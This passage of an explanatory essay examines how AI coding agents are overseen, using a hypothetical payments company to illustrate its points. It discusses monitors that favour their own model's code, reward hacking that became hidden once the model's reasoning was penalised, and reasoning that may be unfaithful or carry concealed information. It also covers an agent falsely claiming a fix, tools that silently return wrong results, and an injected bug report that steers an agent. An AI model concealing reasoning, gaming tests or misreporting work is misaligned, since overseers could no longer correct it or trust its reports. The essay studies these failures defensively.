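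These results could occur without any scheming by the models. A monitor too weak to scheme could still approve the agent's bad work, and from the outside this would look much like collusion. Khullar and colleagues conclude that ruling out deliberate scheming isn't enough.

A new conversation may not remove every kind of favouritism. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly passed code that had failed a test, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the average rate for code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. Most of the weaker judges had ratios between about 0.8 and 1.6. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, the most accurate judge.

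This ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5 usually passed its own failures. If it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 would mean that it passed 10% of its own. GPT-5 tends to fail on harder problems, where any judge is more likely to make mistakes, which could explain part of the ratio. Pombal and colleagues report that favouritism remains after controlling for problem difficulty and judge quality. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, however, the favouritism was much smaller and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced it on those tasks but didn't eliminate it.

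Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, are more sceptical about self-preference. A model that got a hard question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one simply because it is guessing. To check, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured whether the judge chose it as often. When they applied this control to four earlier studies, using 16 models and 9 datasets, about half of the reported cases of self-preference lost statistical significance.

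Their control tests judges that compare two answers, whereas the payments company's monitor scores one change at a time. It also casts little doubt on the findings of Khullar and colleagues, because those compare ratings of the same action in different positions. Still, it is a good reason to doubt any large self-preference figure measured without a similar control.

Labels are another possible cause. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so that writing style couldn't reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Judges scored a set higher when a label attributed it to them and lower when the label named another author, regardless of who had actually picked it. Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote an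 insecure patch usually changed ratings by no more than half a point out of 10. The tasks may explain the difference, since a patch either has a security flaw or doesn't, while a judge of story constraints has little to go on besides the label.

The payments company has less need than researchers to know which explanation is right. If its monitor is the same model as its agent, it may pass a bad change because it misunderstands currency rounding in the same way. Customers would then lose as much money as they would through favouritism. But the cause does affect the remedy. Removing the author's name could fix a bias that comes from labels, but not a misunderstanding that the monitor shares with the agent. A different model might help, provided it doesn't make the same errors.

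### Sensitivity to presentation

Judges' ratings also depend on features of the work that don't affect whether it is correct. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested this by replacing the variable names in code with random strings of different lengths. One-character names lowered the ratings. Names of two or more characters raised them for both correct and incorrect code, and longer names raised them more, even though people would probably find code full of random 24-character names harder to follow.

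At the payments company, a bias like this could lower a harmful change's score from 72 to 68, and the reviewer would then never see it. This could happen without the agent intending it, since the agent might just have picked up a habit of writing long names.

A judge that reads a whole session can go wrong in more ways than one that reads a piece of code. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists preferring longer sessions whether or not the extra steps achieve anything, missing calls to tools that don't exist, and missing wrong values in calls to real tools. The last would worry a payments company most, since a transfer of $1,250 looks much like one of $125.

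Training can also affect how severely a model judges. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models trained for different characters score identical stories, and the scores varied with the judge's character. Judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. If something similar happens with code, a supplier that adjusts a model's character could change what a score of 70 means without anyone at the payments company changing the threshold.

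### Rare harm and silent failure

Even a monitor with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when harmful changes are rare. The payments company's monitor now flags 20 of 400 changes a week, or 5%. Suppose the company buys a better one that flags only 1% of harmless changes and misses 5% of harmful ones. If the agent submits 10,000 changes over 25 weeks and 10 of them are harmful, the new monitor would flag about 100 harmless changes and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

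The monitor flags 95% of the 10 harmful changes, or 9.5 on average. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 99.9. That makes about 109 flags, and fewer than 1 in 10 of them is harmful. In general, if p is the share of changes that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are harmful = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

If 0.1% of cases are harmful (p = 0.001), and the judge misses 5% of those (m = 0.05) and flags 1% of harmless cases (f = 0.01), then 8.7% of the cases it flags are harmful. Reducing the miss rate to zero would raise that share only to 9.1%. For half the flagged cases to be harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

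Suppose the miss rate rises to 50%, perhaps because the supplier replaces the model, the agent moves on to code that the monitor understands badly, or an engineer saves money by putting the monitor's question at the end of the agent's own conversation. The table compares the two cases, along with a monitor that catches nothing.

| Miss rate | Harmful changes flagged | False alarms | Total flags | Harmful changes that go live unreviewed |
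|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 99.9 | 104.9 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |

Ten times as many harmful changes go live when the miss rate is 50%, but the reviewer receives only four or five fewer flagged changes in 25 weeks. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about ten between such periods by chance, so nobody could spot the difference by counting flags. Even the useless monitor keeps the reviewer almost as busy as before, whereas if the monitor crashed, the flags would stop and somebody would probably ask why.

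The reviewer might notice that they found about five harmful changes in 25 weeks instead of nine or ten. But these numbers are small, and an improvement in the agent would cause the same drop. Reading the unflagged changes would give better evidence, though the reviewer would have to read about 2,000 for each harmful one found.

OpenAI can partly check its monitor against employee reports. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently. This is useful evidence, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is little evidence that the monitor catches harm that is hard for both people and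 models to see. The lack of highest-level alerts could mean that nothing that serious happened, or that the monitor missed it.

### When an imperfect monitor helps

A monitor doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. If the payments company had no monitor and no reviewer, all 10 harmful changes would go live. If the monitor missed 50% of them and the reviewer rejected every harmful change in the queue, 5 would go live. The monitor still helps even though the company can't see that it has deteriorated.

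The strongest evidence for this reply comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People blocked 6 commands that auto mode would have allowed, and auto mode blocked 800 that people approved.

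The comparison favours auto mode in some respects. Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and clearly dangerous commands are easier for a classifier to catch than subtle ones. The testers also refused fewer requests as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The study therefore gives good reason to replace a tired person who clicks "approve" all day, but it doesn't show that a monitor is better than an engineer who reads one change carefully.

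Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the result relies on another model to grade the harm.

How much protection a monitor adds also depends on how the company uses the agent afterward. An agent that makes 10 harmful changes would make 20 if the company felt safe enough to double its workload and the share of harmful changes stayed the same. A monitor with a 50% miss rate would then let through 10, as many as the company had with the old workload and no monitor. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. An increase of that size wouldn't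 cancel the benefit of a monitor with a 17% miss rate, which would let through about two of the 12.5 harmful changes. The increase could matter more if the company also gave the agent riskier work.

An average miss rate can hide the misses that matter most. A monitor that caught nine broken page layouts but missed one change that sent customers' payments to the wrong account would have a miss rate of only 10%, despite missing the most serious problem. The average is a better guide when the harms are reversible and similar in size, and nobody is searching for cases that the monitor gets wrong.

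The company could also lose protection by replacing a better check with the monitor. If an engineer used to read every change and now reads only those that score 70 or more, the monitor has added protection only if it misses fewer harmful changes than the engineer did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. At the payments company, an engineer would therefore read every change to the account ledger, including the ones that score 12.

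## The agent's written reasoning

Most current agents write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. The payments company's monitor reads only the finished change, so it has to detect problems from the code alone. Suppose customers complain that refunds are sometimes a cent too high, and the agent submits a fix that drops fractions of a cent. The fix passes all the tests, and the monitor might not flag it. But if the agent had first written that the tests only use whole amounts, so dropping the fraction would be enough to pass them, even a mediocre monitor that read this reasoning should flag the fix.

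*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) studied reward hacking in coding tasks, where a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. It found that reading the model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching this than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor, GPT-4o, was weaker than the model it watched. An agent's explanation is usually easier to follow than its code, so reading the reasoning could help the payments company, which wants a monitor that understands the work but is too weak to scheme.

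An agent's written reasoning is only one source of evidence about it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent can be easy to monitor for one kind of harm and hard for another. The payments company could probably tell from its agent's actions alone that it had emailed out a customer list, but not that it had chosen a bad rounding rule on purpose.

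An overseer who relies on an agent's written reasoning assumes that the agent writes down the reasoning that matters, that the text reflects what drives its actions, and that training hasn't taught the agent to leave out the incriminating parts.

### The case for relying on it for now

Much of the debate starts from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups. Its argument is based partly on how language models work. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps a model can carry out in sequence before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text serves as its working memory. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need that memory,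 some of it should appear in the text.

Models also tend to reason openly when they don't have to. Training can change this tendency, so it is a weaker basis for trust than the need for working memory, which limits what a model is able to do.

Korbak and colleagues recommend reading the reasoning alongside other safeguards, but call the opportunity to do so fragile. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may make its reasoning less readable. If developers reward final answers for looking good, the reasoning may change too, since the same network usually writes both. Even developers who never reward the reasoning directly could affect it by using a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. But Korbak and colleagues accept that supervising the reasoning directly might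 teach models to reason more safely, and they want more research on the trade-off.

The argument from working memory covers only part of the payments company's risk. An agent would need a long plan to move money out through several accounts over a month, but it could drop a fraction of a cent with one line of code and hardly any planning.

### Reasoning that stays off the page

The more a model can reason without writing, the less reasoning its text has to contain. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined what increases this ability. One cause is better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers track progress at this stage with perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about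 as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could later do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the network's design also increased this ability.

Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking perplexity to monitorability and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the link holds, models can become less transparent without anyone deciding to make them so, because developers lower perplexity to improve models, and this also reduces the need for written reasoning.

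In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model), along with a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete without any written reasoning (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Press reports attributed this to a design that runs text through the same layers repeatedly, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. OpenAI released the model even though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was an author of the 2025 position paper and has warned against a race into unmonitorability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that pressure on a developer's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

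Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, raises the possibility that models are becoming safer while becoming harder to monitor. If the payments company's agent made half as many harmful changes, the company could tolerate a monitor with twice the miss rate. But it would need to know that the agent had improved, and some of the evidence for that comes from monitoring.

An agent that can reason without writing may not do so, and some unwritten reasoning is harmless. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) accepts hidden reasoning on tasks that aren't dangerous. Developers would then only have to show that a model can't do dangerous tasks without writing out its reasoning. That seems achievable for an elaborate fraud but hopeless for a bad rounding rule, which a model can produce without writing any reasoning.

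*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking the change by rating the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). The ratings apply to hard problems the model solved. If the answer is right but the text skips a necessary step, the model presumably did that step without writing it down. The ratings aren't designed to detect deliberately misleading text.

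Text can also become hard to read even when it leaves nothing out. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI added plain-language interpretations when it published extracts from its agents' reasoning after a case of misbehaviour. They presume that readers would have struggled with the originals. A reviewer who reads only an interpretation has to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

The payments company might not be able to read the reasoning. Developers may withhold the raw text because competitors could train models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. The company would then depend on the developer's monitoring or on a summary.

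### Whether the text reflects what drives the action

Reasoning text is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful.

A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding a cue that changes the answer, such as a hint in the question, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. If a remark in a bug report leads the payments agent to blame the currency table, but the agent writes that it reached this conclusion through a careful search, its written reasoning is unfaithful.

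A model may also need to write text to reach its answer even when the words don't reflect its calculation, because the extra tokens give it more room to compute. To test for this, researchers can alter or remove parts of the text and check whether performance changes as it would if the model relied on the words.

Finally, a model may use its exact choice or order of words to carry information that an ordinary reader would miss. Researchers test for this by rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model's performance drops, it was relying on something in the wording beyond that meaning.

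No single test detects all of these failures, and no leading developer publishes a full set of results. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios.

An overseer may not need the agent's written reasoning to be completely faithful. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* explicitly does not require it. If the payments agent invents a reason for naming a variable `total`, nobody loses money. The company needs the reasoning to be reliable about anything that would change a reviewer's decision, such as whether the agent knew its fix was wrong.

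Faithful reasoning can still mislead a monitor. Suppose the agent mistakenly believes that a manager has approved a change to the fee table, and says so in its reasoning. A monitor that accepts this explanation will allow the change. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when nobody intends it, and they want developers to test for this. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its auto mode classifier for a similar reason.

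### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In October 2026, Google described a training accident that changed what a model wrote about its own behaviour. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

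The model could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts, as Google wanted, or by writing less about them. A count of mentions falls in both cases. Somebody who saw only the 61% would probably have called the penalty a success, because the reasoning is the obvious place to look for shortcuts. To tell whether the model took fewer shortcuts, the overseer needs evidence from outside the reasoning.

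Google also examined the model's solutions and found that features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training. This finding is from the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The table applies the increase to a hypothetical model that took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training, assuming that shortcuts rose by the same percentage as those features.

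| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadruples, while the number the model mentions falls by only about 10%. The 61% figure is based on a count of hacking-related words, so the model presumably still mentioned most of its shortcuts but wrote less about each one. A monitor that searched for such words would have done much worse than one that read the reasoning carefully, but both would have reported an improvement even though the problem had grown.

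In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, because a model may find more of them during training anyway. The run was also small and wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

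Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The payments company therefore has to trust the developer's training process. A similar mistake that the developer didn't notice would cause a silent, fail-open failure, because the agent's reasoning would look cleaner than before and more of the harmful changes might score below 70.

Researchers also measure controllability, which is a model's ability to alter its written reasoning when asked. A model with little control over its written reasoning would find it hard to hide anything there deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across leading models. Davies and Bearman report that by September, OpenAI had found substantially higher controllability in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier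 models, and Anthropic had found a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase controllability.

Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon as no more able to control its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This offers limited reassurance because, as Cheng points out, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the test of this ability than all current models. The test didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knew this at the time. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone, but overseers can no longer assume that it is unable to do so.

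Training may also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no direct feedback about what a particular monitor would flag. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor.

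*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) acknowledges that the method is limited because no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to write reasoning that looks monitorable while still being able to conceal things selectively. Reasoning can also make an action predictable without revealing why the agent chose it. If the payments agent writes that it will drop the fraction, a reader can predict the code perfectly and still not know that the agent chose this rule to get past the tests.

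The payments company could rely less on the reasoning by letting it count only against a change. The monitor would score the code without the reasoning, then score the reasoning separately, and the gate would use the higher score. If the code scores 75 and the reasoning scores 10, a reviewer still reads the change, however tidy or persuasive the reasoning is. This would cause more false alarms, since agents sometimes consider bad ideas and reject them.

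This arrangement still misses a harmful change that looks innocent in both places. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### What else oversight relies on

In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) ask the same kind of question about oversight in general. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and other organisations, reviewed the literature, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade.

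They consider written reasoning the most informative signal at present, but other oversight methods also rely on convenient properties of AI systems. Agents now store memories and communicate with one another in text, which people can read. Future systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own networks while in use. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal activity, but only if the model represents things in ways people can interpret. Tests before release work better when models can't recognise them.

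Developers didn't design most of these properties to help overseers, and Taylor and colleagues expect many of them to erode unless somebody intervenes. Methods of reading a model's internal activity are promising, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. The report's estimates are judgements about the future, so they should carry less weight than measurements. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they had been tracking were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

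A loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of these properties. Davies and Bearman checked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report on five aspects of written reasoning: outside access to the text and the model's basic design, readability, faithfulness, the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and how much the reasoning helps a monitor. At least one company had reported on each, but none had reported on all five, and their methods differed too much for direct comparison.

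### Whether watching actions would be enough

If written reasoning stopped being useful, overseers could still watch what agents do. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm, either alone or with further safeguards such as blocking or reversing suspicious actions, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report. If these measures aren't enough, developers can rely less on safeguards while a model is in use and need stronger evidence before release that it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims people intended.

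There is a reasonable case for relying on actions, because the payments agent can't lose customers' money just by thinking. To do that it has to change code, move data or call a tool, and the company can check those actions however the agent reasons. If the company can also undo a change before it affects any payments, it can tolerate missing some harmful changes at first.

The argument against relying on actions alone is that somebody has to recognise a harmful action as harmful. Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring actions as a minimum for oversight that isn't sufficient on its own, because it works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Deleting the account ledger is obviously incriminating, but dropping a fraction of a cent may look like ordinary maintenance until the accounts fail to balance. As agents take on work that people understand less well, more of their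 harmful actions could be hard to recognise.

The reasoning can also affect what the company does after it finds a harmful change, because the agent may write the same code by mistake or on purpose. If the agent misunderstood a currency rule, an engineer can correct the rule and add a test. If it knowingly submitted a wrong fix, the company should probably suspend the agent and reread its earlier work.

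The answer therefore depends on the work. The payments company can measure it for its own work by planting harmful changes among ordinary ones and running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning. Suppose the monitor misses 40% of the harmful changes with only the actions and 15% with the reasoning as well. The reasoning then reduces the miss rate by 25 percentage points, an improvement that Davies and Bearman call uplift.

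If the uplift later falls to zero, the company should check the miss rates with and without the reasoning before deciding what to do. If both are 15%, monitoring actions alone has improved enough to match monitoring with the reasoning, and the company can worry less about the reasoning. If both are 40%, the reasoning no longer helps, and the company needs another way to catch the changes it used to reveal.

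## Tools and the data they return

An agent learns the results of its actions from its tools, so it can reason honestly, write down all of its reasoning and still be wrong about what happened. To test a change, the payments agent writes a request that names a tool, such as `run_tests`, and a folder. The harness, the ordinary code that carries out the agent's tool calls, starts the test runner. The runner looks for tests, executes them and returns an exit code, which is 0 for success. A small wrapper program turns the 0 into "All tests passed", and the harness adds that sentence to the text the agent reads next. The agent repeats it in the description of its change, where the monitor and the reviewer read it.

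The agent, the monitor and the reviewer all rely on one sentence, and none of them saw a test run. The error could be in the runner, the wrapper or the harness, so *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, examines the whole chain from agent to tool. Other software between the tool and the model seldom adds a check. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed programs that run models, as well as gateways that pass requests to models, and found none that annotates even a failed tool result before the model reads it.

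A tool can mislead those who rely on it by returning a wrong result with no sign of error, passing on text that an outsider wrote to steer the agent, or doing something its description leaves out.

### Wrong results that look right

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a calculator they had deliberately broken. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it, even for problems they could solve alone. A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped a lot, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning from 46% to 81%.

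Those models are old now, and they judged one result at a time. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put single faults into longer tasks and recorded whether six newer models treated the result as a problem. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% probably includes some cases where a model was suspicious by chance. They detected timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters at about the same rate, 91%, which suggests that they were reacting to the error message more than to the content. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tried it on only two models from one family.

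Agents sometimes pass on false tool results even when they notice a problem. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results of three tools and tested 14 models. The false content reached the final answer in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries by another model and 35.5% for a program that ran code. When the models repeated false content from search or code, they warned the user only 4.2% of the time. In the code runs where they gave the false answer, two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% to 96% of the time. The figure was 4% to 14% for two GPT models, whose developer releases only summaries of their reasoning. A monitor would have had a good chance of catching the Qwen models' errors from their reasoning, but almost none from their answers alone.

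Models may also be more likely to accept a number because a program produced it. In one comparison, six models adopted corrupted calculations 40.2% of the time when the code tool returned them, but 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The models had a tool to call only in the first condition, so the source of the output may not explain the whole gap.

It isn't clear that more reasoning solves the problem. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted less false content, but Kraishan found that reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The measures differ, since Kraishan could count only the problems that an agent mentioned.

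### Checking a result with the same data

A monitor that compares an agent's answer with the tool's output can catch invented figures, but not an answer that follows correctly from bad data. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases and made some tool calls fail. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

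Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that checked figures against the tool outputs. Across all the faults, it cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. For partial data, it cut them only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The total of 32,000 was correct for the rows the agent had, so the check found no error. In more than two thirds of the partial-data runs, the monitor never acted, because it started only after an error message.

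Some online services quietly ignore part of a request, and finding such faults requires evidence beyond the response itself. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research services with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong response to at least one mistake, with some counts up to 691 times too large.

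Their main check sends extra queries whose answers have to add up. Suppose the payments agent asks how many of March's refunds failed. If N is the number the service returns for a query, then

N(March and failed) + N(March and not failed) = N(March)

If 12 of 400 refunds failed, a working service returns 12 for failed refunds, 388 for the rest and 400 for the total. A service that ignores the filter for failure returns 400 for all three. The first count alone can't reveal the error, but the three together do, because the first two should add up to the total.

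Dip and colleagues tested a judge model with and without the results of these extra queries. They also varied whether the judge's verdict was advice to the agent or an order that the harness enforced. The table shows how often seven open-weight models gave wrong answers. With no safeguard, they did so in 74.0% of runs.

| What the judge saw | Verdict was advice | Harness enforced the verdict |
|---|---|---|
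| Tool result without the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Tool result and extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The judge had no evidence to judge by without the extra queries, so enforcing its verdict achieved little. When the queries were added, it flagged most of the bad results, but agents that were free to ignore the flag still reported the bad count in 77.4% of flagged runs. Some stronger models are more likely to act on a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs without help and 11.3% with a warning, although two other GPT-5.6 models were still wrong more than half the time when warned.

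Enforcement mostly replaced wrong answers with "cannot be determined", which is fail-secure but leaves the user without a number. The check also passes any fault that keeps the sums consistent. Dip and colleagues tested their full system, without a model, on six new types of fault, and 24.5% of its answers were still wrong, compared with 61.1% unguarded.

Repeating a tool call works only if the fault goes away. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), a small study of 31 maths problems, making agents reconsider before they answered restored accuracy to 100%, while optional checks left it at about 80%. But each fault affected only one call, and the problems were easy enough to solve without the tool. Dip and colleagues used faults that persisted, and sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong.

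### A test runner that runs no tests

Python's standard test runner used to report success when it found no tests. In *Unittest*, a discussion among Python developers, a contributor to the Debian operating system wrote that packages commonly ran zero tests because the runner had to be given their exact location. If the tests moved, a package could go from running all of them to running none without reporting a failure. Kulkarni, in *Unittest picking up no test is flagged as a failure*, reported a case in Ubuntu, another operating system, where one test job had run no tests for at least three releases. The job counted as a success until Python 3.12 began to treat zero tests as a failure. The fix disabled the job and added no tests.

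Suppose the payments company has also set the gate to require an exit code of 0 from the test runner, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of the test results. An engineer then moves the company's 212 tests to a new folder, but the runner still searches the old one. The agent submits the refund fix that drops fractions of a cent, which one of the moved tests would have caught. The runner finds no tests and, because the company still uses an older version of Python, exits with 0. The fix therefore meets the gate's requirement.

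| Part | What it receives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | "All tests passed" | It stops looking for faults and submits the change |
| Monitor | The code and the agent's description | It gives a score of 55, where a failed test would have raised the score to 80 |
| Gate | A score of 55 and an exit code of 0 | It lets the change go live |
| Reviewer | Nothing, because the score is below 70 | Nobody reads the change |
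| Log | The command, the exit code and the sentence | It accurately stores a false report |

The sandbox works correctly throughout, but it doesn't affect whether the tests ran. If the change had scored 72, the reviewer would have seen it with "All tests passed" at the top. The failure is silent and fail-open, and it affects every change until somebody notices.

The wrapper threw away the number of tests, which was in the runner's full output. The company could pass that number to the gate and require at least 212. It should also count how many tests passed, because a runner can find tests and skip them all. CPython's *unittest runner* no longer returns its special no-tests exit code when every test is skipped. According to Python's documentation, if a file's setup code asks for a skip, none of the file's tests run and the runner reports a skip instead of an error. The payments tests might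 do this if the sandbox blocks their connection to a test database. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, sensibly counts a test file as passing only if at least one test passes and none fails.

All these numbers come from the same runner. To check them, the company could have a separate machine, which the agent can't change, fetch the submitted code and test it with pytest, another Python test runner. If pytest searched the old folder, it would exit with code 5, meaning it found no tests, and the mismatch with the first runner's 0 would reveal the fault. If it searched the new folder, the test with fractions would fail. The company could also add a test that always fails. If a runner still reports success, it can't be running that test.

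The second job needs its own list of folders. If both jobs read the same settings file and it listed only half the folders, they would run the same half of the tests and their results would match.

An agent's change to a program can affect the test results used to judge it, even if the agent never touches the tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent whose edit to Django, a framework for building websites, broke a function that the test runner used. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its tests, but the agent claimed to have fixed the bug. A test that does run may still not check what people think it does. In another case, a patch was supposed to repair a command that flushes a program's output, meaning that it sends on text waiting in temporary storage. The patch instead flushed the output after every write. The test passed because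 it checked that the output had been flushed, but the command still did nothing.

When two readings disagree, the second can be the wrong one. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that its test harness called every test function without the inputs that some of them needed. This defect, discovered after the experiment, affected 282 of the 323 tests counted as invalid. A disagreement between two test jobs should therefore hold the change until an engineer finds out which job is wrong.

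### The confused deputy

A tool can also work correctly and still return text that is dangerous to act on. For example, a tool that fetches bug reports should return exactly what customers wrote, even if one of them wrote an instruction for the agent to remove the approval step for large refunds. The agent can edit the company's code, so it could make this change for a customer who has no access to the code.

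Computer scientists call a program in the agent's position a *confused deputy*. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority leads the program to misuse it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes events at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler there could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had its own permission to write to a system directory, which held its statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

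Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to choose them. It could reject the billing file's name, but the same directory may hold other sensitive files, and the compiler's author can't be expected to know them all. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and its own licence. When the compiler opened a file, nothing tied the request to the authority of the person who had made it.

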